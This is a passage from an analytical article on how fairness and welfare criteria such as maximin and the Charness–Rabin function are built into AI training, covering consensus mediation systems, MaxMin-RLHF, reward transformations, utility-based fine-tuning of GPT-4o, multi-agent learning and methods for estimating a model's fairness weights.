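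Human ratings contain errors too. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice and excluded about a third of them because their two sets of ratings were too inconsistent. Measuring a group's lowest rating directly will therefore also tend to underestimate it.

### Whether one person's 6 equals another's

Identifying the least satisfied person requires a common scale. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that ratings were comparable between participants. But one person may use 6 for anything acceptable, while another reserves it for statements they would sign.

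The scale's labels help somewhat. A 5 meant "somewhat agree" and a 3 "somewhat disagree", so counting the statements that everybody at least somewhat agrees with requires only that people use these words in roughly the same way, not that the points on the scale are equally spaced.

However, the reward model did not learn these levels. Its training data recorded only which of two statements the same participant had rated higher, and it excluded pairs whose ratings differed by 1 point or less. Suppose one participant rates two statements 7 and 5, and another rates them 3 and 1. The first participant agrees with both statements and the second disagrees with both, but their ratings produce the same training label, which is that the first statement is better.

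Adding a constant to all of one person's scores for a question therefore doesn't change how well the scores fit the training data, but it can change which statement has the highest minimum score, as in the earlier example of Ann and Ben. A network may learn sensible levels because it uses the same parameters for everybody, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

The methods differ in how far they depend on a common scale:

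| Method of selection | Adding a constant to one person's scores | Multiplying one person's scores by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Never changes the choice | Can change the choice |
| Highest product (all scores positive) | Can change the choice | Never changes the choice |
| Highest minimum | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Vote based on each person's ranking | Never changes the choice | Never changes the choice |

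A designer could rescale each person's ratings so that their least favourite option scores 0 and their favourite scores 1. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but also real differences in how much they care. Somebody who barely minds which option wins would get the same range as somebody who finds one of them intolerable. A better remedy would be to train the reward model on the ratings themselves, or to ask people separately which options they could accept.

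The raters in the previous section, who had different values of δ, show why it is risky to compare raw scores. The group with δ = 0.95 gave each of the three divisions of money its lowest score, so a system that maximised the lowest score would rank the divisions as that group did. The group's scores were lower because W puts less weight on the total when δ is high, not because the group was worse off than the others.

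Maximising the minimum also rewards exaggeration. If a participant gives a 7 to their favourite statement and a 1 to everything else, every other statement has a minimum of 1, so their favourite wins unless somebody else gives it a 1. The DeepMind system predicts ratings from written opinions, so a participant would have to exaggerate in what they write, which is less direct but still possible.

Even if ratings are honest and comparable, the person who gives the lowest rating may not be the person with the lowest payoff. If a group discusses a tax on the rich, its wealthiest member may well object most strongly to a statement in favour. The Rawlsian version of the function would then give priority to that member's objection, although Rawls was concerned with people's positions in society rather than how much they agreed with a text.

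### Predicted votes instead of predicted ratings

A later system from the same laboratory, the Habermas Machine, avoids comparing ratings between people. It also has a language model that proposes statements and a reward model that predicts how much each person will agree with them. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that it converts each person's predicted ratings into a ranking and then holds a simulated election among the statements.

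The votes are counted with the Schulze rule, which selects the option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote, if there is one, and has a procedure for when there isn't. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes two stages. In the first, the system samples 16 statements and a simulated election selects one, and this repeats until there are four. In the second, the real group members rank those four, and the Schulze rule picks the winner. The final stage therefore uses actual votes instead of predictions, although a bad prediction may already have eliminated a statement that the group would have preferred. Participants can also criticise the winning statement, and the system then revises it in response.

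DeepMind's page for the study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), reports results from 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often moved closer together after the discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent preferred the system's statements, and that the system took up dissenting views instead of simply appealing to the majority.

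But the Schulze rule does not guarantee this. If three members of a group of five rank the same statement first, it wins no matter how much the other two dislike it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that a system of this kind should guarantee minorities some influence in every possible discussion. A welfare function with a high α was meant to offer such protection, so moving from ratings to rankings solved the comparability problem but gave up the explicit priority for the least satisfied person.

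*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's (2025) argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation in which people reach their own conclusions. Volpe points out that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom DeepMind named the system, did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus.

### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

The DeepMind systems select a statement for a handful of people whose opinions they take as input. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied maximin to training a general assistant, with groups of raters in place of individuals.

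Their method first has to find the groups, since preference data rarely identifies them. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that gives that rater's choices the highest probability. It then retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit mixture models like those economists use to find types of people in dictator games.

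The next stage trains the language model to maximise the lowest average reward of any group, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each training step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward and adjusts the language model to raise the lowest one. This corresponds to the Charness–Rabin criterion with δ = 1 and groups' average rewards as payoffs. Every group counts equally, whether it contains 1 percent or 99 percent of raters. Because the minimum applies to averages over many prompts, a group can do very badly on some prompts without affecting the objective, as long as it does well on others.

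#### The impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that a single reward model cannot serve groups with different preferences. A model fitted to pooled data learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. Suppose 90 percent of raters belong to a majority that chooses answer A over B 90 percent of the time, and the rest belong to a minority that chooses A only 10 percent of the time. The pooled model predicts that raters choose A 82 percent of the time, which is 8 percentage points below the majority's true rate and 72 points above the minority's. The theorem uses this difference to set a lower limit on how much a group loses compared with a language model trained for that group alone.

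The argument holds for two groups, but the proof fails for three or more because differences between groups can cancel. Suppose three groups of equal size choose A over B 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time. The pooled figure is 50 percent, which matches the middle group's rate, although the theorem implies that this group must lose something.

Maximin changes how the loss is divided between groups, but the theorem does not show that it removes the loss. MaxMin-RLHF still produces one language model for everybody, so groups with conflicting preferences cannot each have the model that would suit them best.

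#### Measured gains

In a small test, 80 percent of simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 percent wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short reviews. The two preferences did not conflict, so one model could satisfy both groups.

The larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and three pairs of groups with opposite preferences. In one pair, for example, one group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the raters and to judge how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. The table averages the results over the three pairs.

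| Training method | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| One reward model, first group twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% | 52.3% |
| One reward model, first group 6 times as large | 55.0% | 48.0% | 51.5% |
| One reward model, first group 10 times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |

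With a single reward model, the second group did worse as its share of the data shrank. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it preferred the original model to the trained one. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method improved the minority's result by more than 33 percent, which matches the relative increase from 45 to 60 percent in the pair with the largest gain. The average increase across all three pairs was about 12 percentage points.

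This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers describe the data for the separate reward models as evenly divided between the two groups. The average gain over a single reward model trained on equal groups was only about 3 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points if each prompt counts once. The minority's larger gain is therefore much better supported than the overall advantage over a single model trained on balanced data.

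The method put every simulated rater in the correct group after four rounds. Real people rarely have preferences as clearly opposed as those of the simulated raters, and their groups may overlap.

Comparability is a problem here as well, because each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would not change any predicted choice, but it could change which group the algorithm treats as worst off throughout training. A designer could set each group's average score for the starting model's answers to zero. Maximin would then maximize the smallest improvement over the starting model, even if that model already served some groups much better than others. The groups' scores would still need a common unit.

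### Qualities of an answer in place of people

Welfare functions can also combine several scores for the same answer. Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then add the two scores. A very helpful but dangerous answer can then receive the same total as one with moderate scores for both.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, adapted a function that economists use to describe how extra consumption becomes less valuable as a person gets richer. Before adding the scores, they transform a score r as follows:

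f(r) = [(r − t + 1)^(1−c) − 1] / (1 − c) if r is above t

f(r) = b · (r − t) if r is at or below t

Here t is the threshold for a satisfactory score, b sets the penalty for scores below it, and c sets how quickly gains above it lose value. At c = 1, the first line becomes the natural logarithm of r − t + 1.

After trying a small set of values, the researchers chose t = 0, b = 2 and c = 1 for harmlessness and left helpfulness unchanged. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Before the transformation, both answers total 1. After it, the first totals 3 − 4 = −1 and the second totals 0.5 + ln(1.5), or about 0.9.

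The researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters and had a larger language model compare its answers with those of a model trained on plain totals. The judge considered the new model's answers less harmful in 75 percent of comparisons that were not ties, and more helpful in 52 percent. In a version for a 2026 workshop, Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2026) also report what happened when they removed each part of the transformation:

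| Penalty below threshold (b) | Diminishing value above threshold (c) | Less harmful | Ties on harm | More helpful | Ties on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

With c = 0, gains above the threshold kept their full value, and the model became more helpful but lost some of its advantage on harm. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra penalty for low scores. In the second row, the model avoided answering questions, which is puzzling because a weaker penalty for harm should make a model less cautious. The researchers acknowledge that the method is somewhat sensitive to its settings, and results from one small model may not carry over to larger ones.

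The threshold also depends on the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores, so a value such as t = 0 would have to change if a developer retrained the model. Here, though, developers can choose t by testing which value gives good answers. No comparable test can set the right zero point between two people, because people may disagree about what counts as a good result. The argument for using the transformation to protect the lowest score is also practical here rather than one of justice, because harmlessness can't be treated unfairly as a person can.

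### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Before developers combine ratings, they have to decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function to make this decision. In the paper's setting, a language model reads a profile of each person and predicts which of two answers that person would prefer. Developers can replace only some of these predictions with people's real choices.

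The payoff in this welfare function is how accurately the training data represents a person. For each comparison, the error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, which counts as 1 or 0. A real choice has an error of zero. A person's payoff U is 1 minus their average error, and the welfare function is

J = sum over people of (weight · (U + 0.5)^p / p)

At p = 1, only the weighted average of the payoffs matters. Lower values of p give priority to people whom the data represents poorly. At p = −5, for example, the same reduction in error counts about 1.6 times as much for a person with a payoff of 0.75 as for one with a payoff of 0.85. Developers can also give a chosen group a larger weight.

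The errors are unknown until people are asked, so the method estimates them by checking the original model's predictions against those of three other language models. It then repeatedly picks the comparison that would raise estimated welfare most. Ding and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the best selection according to the estimates.

The test used synthetic profiles from four world regions and allowed up to a fifth of the choices to be collected. With equal weights and p = 1, the average payoff rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, versus 0.85 when comparisons were picked at random. For the tenth of profiles with the lowest payoffs, the average rose from about 0.77 to 0.87, versus 0.82 with random selection.

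As in the DeepMind experiment, the inequality parameter made little difference when everyone had equal weight. Lowering p from 1 to −5 raised the average payoff of the lowest tenth by at most 0.003. One likely reason is that the largest errors tend to occur for people whom the data represents worst, so a method designed only to raise the average already queries them often. Doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles had a much larger effect. At p = 1, it raised their average payoff by 0.09 to 0.10 and used more than a third of the budget on them, but it lowered everyone else's payoff somewhat. Lowering p to −5 made that loss smaller.

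The researchers also trained language models on the resulting data. When they prioritized both the chosen group and badly represented profiles, collecting a fifth of the choices gave 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement in predicting preferences that a complete set would have given. But in the two regions where they compared four combinations of weight and p, each measure of the models' accuracy for the profiles used in training varied by no more than 0.0013. The selection method mattered more, with gains of at least 0.0037 over random selection.

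Accuracy is easier to compare between people than agreement is, because the error has the same definition and range for everyone. Two people with a payoff of 0.8 can still lose different amounts, since a wrong prediction about medical advice matters more than one about tone. The training experiment also used synthetic preferences, so it does not show whether the method would identify the real people whose preferences a language model predicts least accurately.

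## Training a model to act on a stated utility function

The methods so far start from people's ratings, or from predictions of them. A designer can instead write down a utility function, calculate the best action under it in many invented situations, and train a model to give those answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

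Their function is not the Charness–Rabin function. It has no term for the lowest payoff, and the group total enters it only indirectly.

### Envy, guilt and a Kantian term

Lu and colleagues took their function from an experiment with human participants by van Leeuwen and Alger (2024):

U = (1 − κ) · own payoff + κ · own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α · amount behind − β · amount ahead

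Each quantity is an average over the ways the game could go, weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is. The weights α (envy) and β (guilt) have the same role as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. The weight κ (kappa) measures Kantian concern, named after Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

In these games, each player is equally likely to have either role. The Kantian payoff is therefore half the total that the two players would get if both used the same strategy. The actual total may be quite different, because the other player may use a different strategy.

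The researchers used the full function only to describe behaviour. For training, they set the envy and guilt terms to zero and created two agents, a self-interested one with κ = 0 and a "moral" one with κ = 0.5.

### Making the training examples

All the training examples were versions of a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. One player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before making their own. Both get R if they cooperate and P if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where T > R > P > S. The researchers gave each agent the average beliefs of participants in the earlier experiment. Those participants expected first movers to cooperate 33 percent of the time, and second movers to cooperate 28 percent of the time after cooperation and 11 percent after defection.

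In one example, T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. A first mover who cooperates expects 0.28 · 81 + 0.72 · 34 = 47.2 points, while one who defects expects 0.11 · 90 + 0.89 · 38 = 43.7. The self-interested agent should therefore cooperate when it moves first. When it moves second, it should defect, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. The table gives the scores of three of the eight possible strategies, averaged over both roles.

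| Strategy | Expected own payoff | Payoff if both players use it | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, and respond in kind | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Cooperate first, but always defect second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The self-interested agent should choose the strategy in the second row and the moral agent the one in the first.

Each agent had 400 such examples, all with different payoffs. In 80 percent of them, the best strategy for that agent differed from the best strategy for other types, such as altruists and inequality-averse players. Without this filter, the model could have learned to give the right answers by following another type's preferences. Each example contained a worked calculation and the answer, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained GPT-4o to reproduce both.

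### Results in three games

Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six Prisoner's Dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, with 50 sessions each. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who can return part of the proceeds or keep everything. The last column gives the choice that maximises the player's own payoff, where that choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the other player.

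| Decision | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent | Self-interest requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 97% | 100% | 98% | – |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Cooperates after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Invests | 97% | 100% | 99% | – |
| Returns money | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Offers an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

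The second row shows that training can produce an effect that prompting did not. When the researchers only prompted GPT-4o to be self-interested, it still cooperated almost every time after the other player cooperated.

The results are much weaker in the two games that were not in the training data. The self-interested agent returned money in more than half of the trust games, although keeping it always paid more. In the ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points, and each rejection left both players with 10. It therefore gave up 5 points to reduce the other player's payoff by 75, as a strongly inequality-averse person might. The moral agent accepted only 2 percent of these offers, although the paper's own account of the theory implies that a Kantian player should accept any offer.

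The self-interested agent's actions also conflicted with its stated beliefs. It always cooperated as first mover, although it expected the second mover to cooperate about 50 percent of the time if it cooperated and almost as often if it defected. In the game with T = 90, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 10, these beliefs imply an expected 36 points for cooperating and 56 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their filter selected too many examples in which cooperating first was correct. Even with the beliefs used in training, defecting first would have had a higher expected payoff in five of the six test games. The agent seems to have learned a common answer instead of how to calculate the best action.

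The self-interested agent returned money in 55 percent of trust games when it was given identity cues, such as a message describing what kind of decision maker it is, and in 9 percent without them. This is a large difference for an agent whose preferences are supposed to be fixed, although the paper concludes that the cues had little effect.

### Intended and estimated weights

Lu and colleagues then fitted the full utility function to the agents' choices with the logit method that economists use for human participants.

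| Weight | Self-interested: intended | Self-interested: estimated | Moral: intended | Moral: estimated | GPT-4o before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Guilt (β) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Kantian concern (κ) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The moral agent's Kantian weight (κ) came close to its target, but the self-interested agent's moved away from its target. Guilt fell in both agents but stayed well above zero. In the self-interested agent it was 0.22, nearly the same as the 0.24 estimated for people. The researchers note that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, because the actual and imagined payoffs are then almost equal. They also caution that the weights summarise behaviour and may not correspond to anything inside the model.

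Training also raised the safety score on StrongREJECT, a test of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, from 0.22 to 0.84. The improvement is welcome, but a designer could not have predicted it from the utility function, and so cannot assume that fine-tuning changes only the intended weights.

### Autonomous cars and prices

To see whether the preferences carried over to other settings, Lu and colleagues asked the agents about autonomous cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. All the agents judged it moral to save the pedestrians, but they differed when rating, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that always saves the most lives. The moral agent's ratings averaged 66 when it imagined riding with a family member and 67 with a coworker. The self-interested agent's ratings averaged 20 with a family member and 87.5 with a coworker.

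The researchers interpret the second pair of numbers as self-interest responding to personal stakes. However, the agent would be a passenger in both cases, so self-interest should favour a car that protects passengers, yet the agent rated its willingness to buy one at 0 and 1. The answers averaging 20 were also split. Their standard deviation was 40, as it would be if a fifth of them were 100 and the rest 0. The moral agent's ratings were close to those of GPT-4o before training, which were 66 and 71.

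In the pricing test, two copies of an agent sold competing products for 300 rounds. If each seller maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge 1.47. A price of 1.93 would maximise their joint profit. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

| Sellers | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
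| Self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues consider the moral agents' low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but their utility function implies higher prices. A Kantian seller would choose the price that earned it the most if its rival charged the same, which is 1.93. With κ = 0.5, two sellers who maximised the function in a single round would each charge about 1.71, well above the self-interested price of 1.47. The moral agents charged less than the self-interested ones under both prompts. With three runs per condition, part of the difference may be chance, but the low prices are not evidence that the agents were maximising the function.

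### Using the procedure for the Charness–Rabin function

A designer could use the same procedure with the Charness–Rabin function, V. The designer would have to choose λ and δ in advance, decide which person counts as the chooser, and list a payoff for everyone under each option. The designer could start with simple allocations, which require no assumptions about how another player will respond.

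The examples would need groups of at least three people and options that the criteria rank differently. In the table, λ and δ are both 0.5.

| Option | Chooser | Second person | Third person | Lowest | Total | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 525 |
| B | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 | 450 |
| C | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,300 | 450 |
| D | 500 | 450 | 200 | 200 | 1,150 | 587.5 |

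Option A is best under self-interest, B under maximin and C under the total-payoff criterion. D is best only under a mixture of criteria, so a model that learned just one of the three would get this example wrong. But someone with moderate inequality aversion would also choose D, so the training set would also need cases where the Charness–Rabin and Fehr–Schmidt functions disagree, such as a gift to a richer person that costs the giver nothing.

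When outcomes are uncertain, a designer must also decide whether to apply the function before or after averaging, a choice Lu and colleagues did not face. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people 800 and the other 200. The lowest payoff will be 200 whichever way the coin lands, but each person's expected payoff is 500. If the designer applies the function to each outcome and then averages, a certain 400 for each person is better than the coin toss when δ is above 0.5 (leaving own payoff aside). If the designer averages each person's payoffs first, the coin toss is better for every δ. The order doesn't change the results for own payoff or the total.

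Training on the best action alone also discards how much better it is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoided this when they trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to financial risk. A language model gives each possible next word or symbol a score, and the logit formula turns the scores into probabilities. They trained the model so that the gap between its scores for the answers "A" and "B" matched a target, which for the Charness–Rabin function would be

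target gap = precision · [V(A) − V(B)]

For a chooser with λ = δ = 0.5, V is 862.5 for the even division in the Berkeley game and 825 for the uneven one. At a precision of 0.01, the target gap is 0.375, so the trained model should choose the even division 59 percent of the time. If the training examples recorded only the best action, the model would learn to choose the even division every time.

Buchanan and Foster tested their model on new pairs of investments. For intended risk-aversion weights of 0.0001 and 0.0045, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but by their reported standard errors, each target is about four standard errors from its estimate. The differences are still small in practical terms, and far smaller than those for GPT-4o's guilt and Kantian weights. The task was also easier, because the training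 and test questions had the same form and the model answered with a single letter.

### Social terms in multi-agent learning

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have built social preferences into training since at least 2018. In their experiments, several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared simulated world, each from its own reward. In the game Clean Up, for example, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if one of them cleans a river, which earns no points. Agents that pursue only their own reward usually fail to keep the river clean.

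*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to build social preferences into an agent's reward. Hughes and colleagues subtracted the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties from each agent's reward, while Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced the reward with a weighted sum of the agent's own reward and the others'. Wei and colleagues used the CES function, which combines concern for others with concern for equality. Their agents earned more in total, and shared it more equally, than selfish or inequality-averse agents.

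One common version adds the average reward of the other agents:

new reward = own reward + a · average reward of the others

This is the Charness–Rabin function with δ = 0, which means the agents have no special concern for whoever is worst off. In a group of N agents, a = λ(N − 1), so a is 2 with five agents and λ = 0.5.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) found that the settings with the highest total reward often left one agent with almost nothing, because some agent has to do the unrewarded work. The main experiment compared agents that could see one another's rewards with agents that had to estimate them. In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents that relied on estimates earned more in total than those that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples so that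 more will grow, seeing the true rewards gave the highest total, but nearly all of the additional reward went to one agent.

Social terms can also backfire when agents start from unequal positions. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence.

| First prisoner | Prisoner with earlier conviction | Sentences in years | Rescaled payoffs |
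|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 and 6 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 and 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 and 7 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

If the first prisoner cooperates, the other can narrow the gap between their sentences from five years to two by defecting, so inequality aversion strengthens the temptation to defect. The Charness–Rabin criterion W has a similar problem. When δ is above 0.5, it ranks this one-sided defection above mutual cooperation because the longest sentence falls from six years to five, even though the total rises from seven to eight.

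Demir and colleagues propose measuring each agent's reward relative to its own best and worst results, as in the last column. W then ranks mutual cooperation first for every δ. But rescaling also removes the second prisoner's five extra years from the comparison. That makes sense if the aim is to tell who is cooperating, but less sense if it is to help whoever is worse off, because the second prisoner still serves those years.

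Maximin has also appeared in this field. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an automated researcher rewrote the instructions for a language model that writes strategies for Clean Up, to raise the lowest reward of any agent. It warned the model against a result in which eight agents earn 200 each and two lose 100 each, and told it to rotate the cleaning. If rotation gave all ten agents 100, the total would fall from 1,400 to 1,000, but rotation would have the higher W when δ is above two thirds.

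No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a model on own payoff, lowest payoff and group total together. Existing work covers special cases, such as self-interest (λ = 0) and the group total (δ = 0). *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark in which language models allocate resources, leaves training on Rawlsian or egalitarian principles to future work.

### Whose payoff is "own"

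In a laboratory game, the experimenter tells the player which payoff is theirs. A deployed AI system has no obvious equivalent. Its "own payoff" could be the score its developers train it on, its user's interest, or the interest of its operator, the company that provides the service.

Suppose an assistant arranges a delivery, and each option divides the gains between the user, the company that operates the assistant and a courier. With λ = δ = 0.5, the Charness–Rabin function gives these results:

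| Option | User | Company | Courier | V if own = user | V if own = company | W alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 10 | 35 | 55 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 60 |

The assistant chooses A if it acts for the user, B if it acts for the company and C if nobody's payoff gets extra weight. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the courier could not predict the choice from published values of λ and δ alone. If λ were above 0.75, the assistant would choose C whether it acted for the user or the company.

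If own payoff is the assistant's score, the choice depends on how developers calculate it. One point for every completed delivery adds the same amount to each option, so the assistant still chooses C. If the score is instead the user's rating, with 5 stars for A, 1 for B and 4 for C, the assistant again chooses C, with a V of 32 against 27.5 for A. But if the developers express the same ratings out of 100, as 100, 20 and 80, it chooses A, with a V of 75 against 70 for C, so the choice depends on an arbitrary scale.

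A score is a training signal rather than a benefit to anyone, so there is little reason to weigh it against a courier's pay. The user's payoff makes more sense for a personal assistant, and W alone makes more sense for a system that divides resources on behalf of the public. It is harder to say when the company's interest should get extra weight. If it does, users should know, because they may assume the assistant is acting for them.

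### Who is affected, and by how much

The designer must also decide who belongs to the group. If the delivery assistant's designer forgets the courier, W at δ = 0.5 becomes 50 for A and B and 45 for C, so C, the even division, drops from first place to last.

The pricing experiment leaves out its customers in the same way. Both sellers earn most when each charges 1.93, so W applied to the sellers alone is highest at that price for every δ. Raising the price from 1.47 to 1.93 increases their joint profit from 44.6 to 67.5 but, by the standard formula for this demand model, reduces the customers' gain from about 71.5 to 32.7. With customers included and δ = 0, the best price is 1.00, which just covers the cost of each unit.

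The customers' combined gain is enough to calculate the total payoff but not the lowest one. For any δ above 0, somebody would have to estimate each customer's gain, or at least identify those who gain least. Maximin requires more detailed information than the total-payoff criterion, often about people whose circumstances are poorly documented.

An agent can estimate others' payoffs by imagining itself in their place. The agents in Mohamed and colleagues' experiment do this by learning a model of what earns them a reward and applying it to what they see happen to others. This works when everybody values the same things, as in a game where every apple is worth a point. Otherwise, the estimate shows what the agent would have gained in the other's position. Applying a model of one user's preferences to a neighbour could lead to the same error, for example by counting late-night noise as harmless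 because the user sleeps soundly.

The period over which payoffs are counted matters too. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, even if it is about to collect the apples that will grow as a result. Mohamed and colleagues tried adding a prediction of future rewards to correct for this. They also kept a ledger across repeated games and used it to discount gains for agents that had been ahead before. This led the agents to share a job that lowered the payoff of whoever did it and had always fallen to the same ones. A system that assigns hospital shifts would need a similar record. If it considers each week separately, the lowest payoff in every rota may be acceptable even though the same nurse gets the worst shifts all year.

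## Measuring which criteria a trained model follows

Lu and colleagues had to fit a utility function to their GPT-4o agents' choices to discover that the agents had kept a guilt weight nobody intended. Developers can run the same check on any model, whether they trained it on a written function or on human ratings.

### Estimating a model's weights

A test for δ needs pairs of allocations whose ranking under W depends on δ, as in the Barcelona spectator games. Each prompt states what everyone would receive under options A and B, makes the model a spectator and asks for a single letter. The tester uses the logit formula to fit δ and the precision to most of the answers, then checks whether the fitted values predict the rest. If they predict new choices no better than a simple rule, such as always expecting the most common answer, the tester learns little about the model from them.

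Language models are in some ways easier to test than people, because they can answer thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation. With open models, the tester can also read the scores for "A" and "B" directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly for choices between investments, and used repeated answers for proprietary models. The fitted precision partly reflects the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A score gap that gives one option a 59 percent chance at a temperature of 1 gives it 67 percent at 0.5. The estimate of δ should not change with temperature, because it depends on the relative size of the gaps.

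Before fitting weights, the tester can check whether the choices are consistent enough to come from a utility function. Seror (2025) did this for 39 models in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 possible sets of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Choices are inconsistent if they imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that the model prefers one set to another and also the reverse. Seven models were more consistent than 95 percent of simulated datasets with random choices, and about two would have passed this test by chance. Weights fitted to the other models' answers would be hard to interpret, although the limited options in each round could have forced some inconsistency.

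The weights estimated from a model's choices should also stay the same when the prompt changes but the payoffs don't. Suppose a model acts as a spectator in the Berkeley game with a known precision of 0.01. It chooses the even division 80 percent of the time when the prompt lists that option first, but 40 percent when it comes second. The first figure implies a δ of 0.61 and the second a δ of 0.10, a difference that a tester who used only one order would miss. If position adds a constant to the score gap, averaging the gaps from the two orders removes that constant and gives a δ of 0.35.

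Buchanan and Foster found effects of this kind in the twelve models they tested. The models ranked investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. All were averse to risk, some much more than others. But moving an option to another position or adding a clearly worse third option could change the strength of a preference. The researchers note that such shifts alter the choice only when a model is nearly indifferent. Estimates of δ are especially sensitive to these shifts because the most informative questions about δ are those close to a model's switching point.

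A further problem is that the training data probably includes descriptions of the best-known experiments. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model on Charness and Rabin's dictator games. Llama chose more selfishly, while the others tended to choose the higher total payoff. All four were almost certainly trained on the original article, so a tester should use new payoffs and settings.

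### Wording in dictator games

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the prompt affects models' choices in the classic dictator game. The study gave eight models ten neutral wordings of the same instruction and ran each wording ten times. It also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions to the model.

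Most of the models typically split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. The Claude and DeepSeek models stayed close to an equal split throughout. Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini became more generous under long system prompts written for the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots. Gemini also gave away far more when the currency in the prompt was "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". No stable value of λ can explain that difference, because the payoffs are the same.

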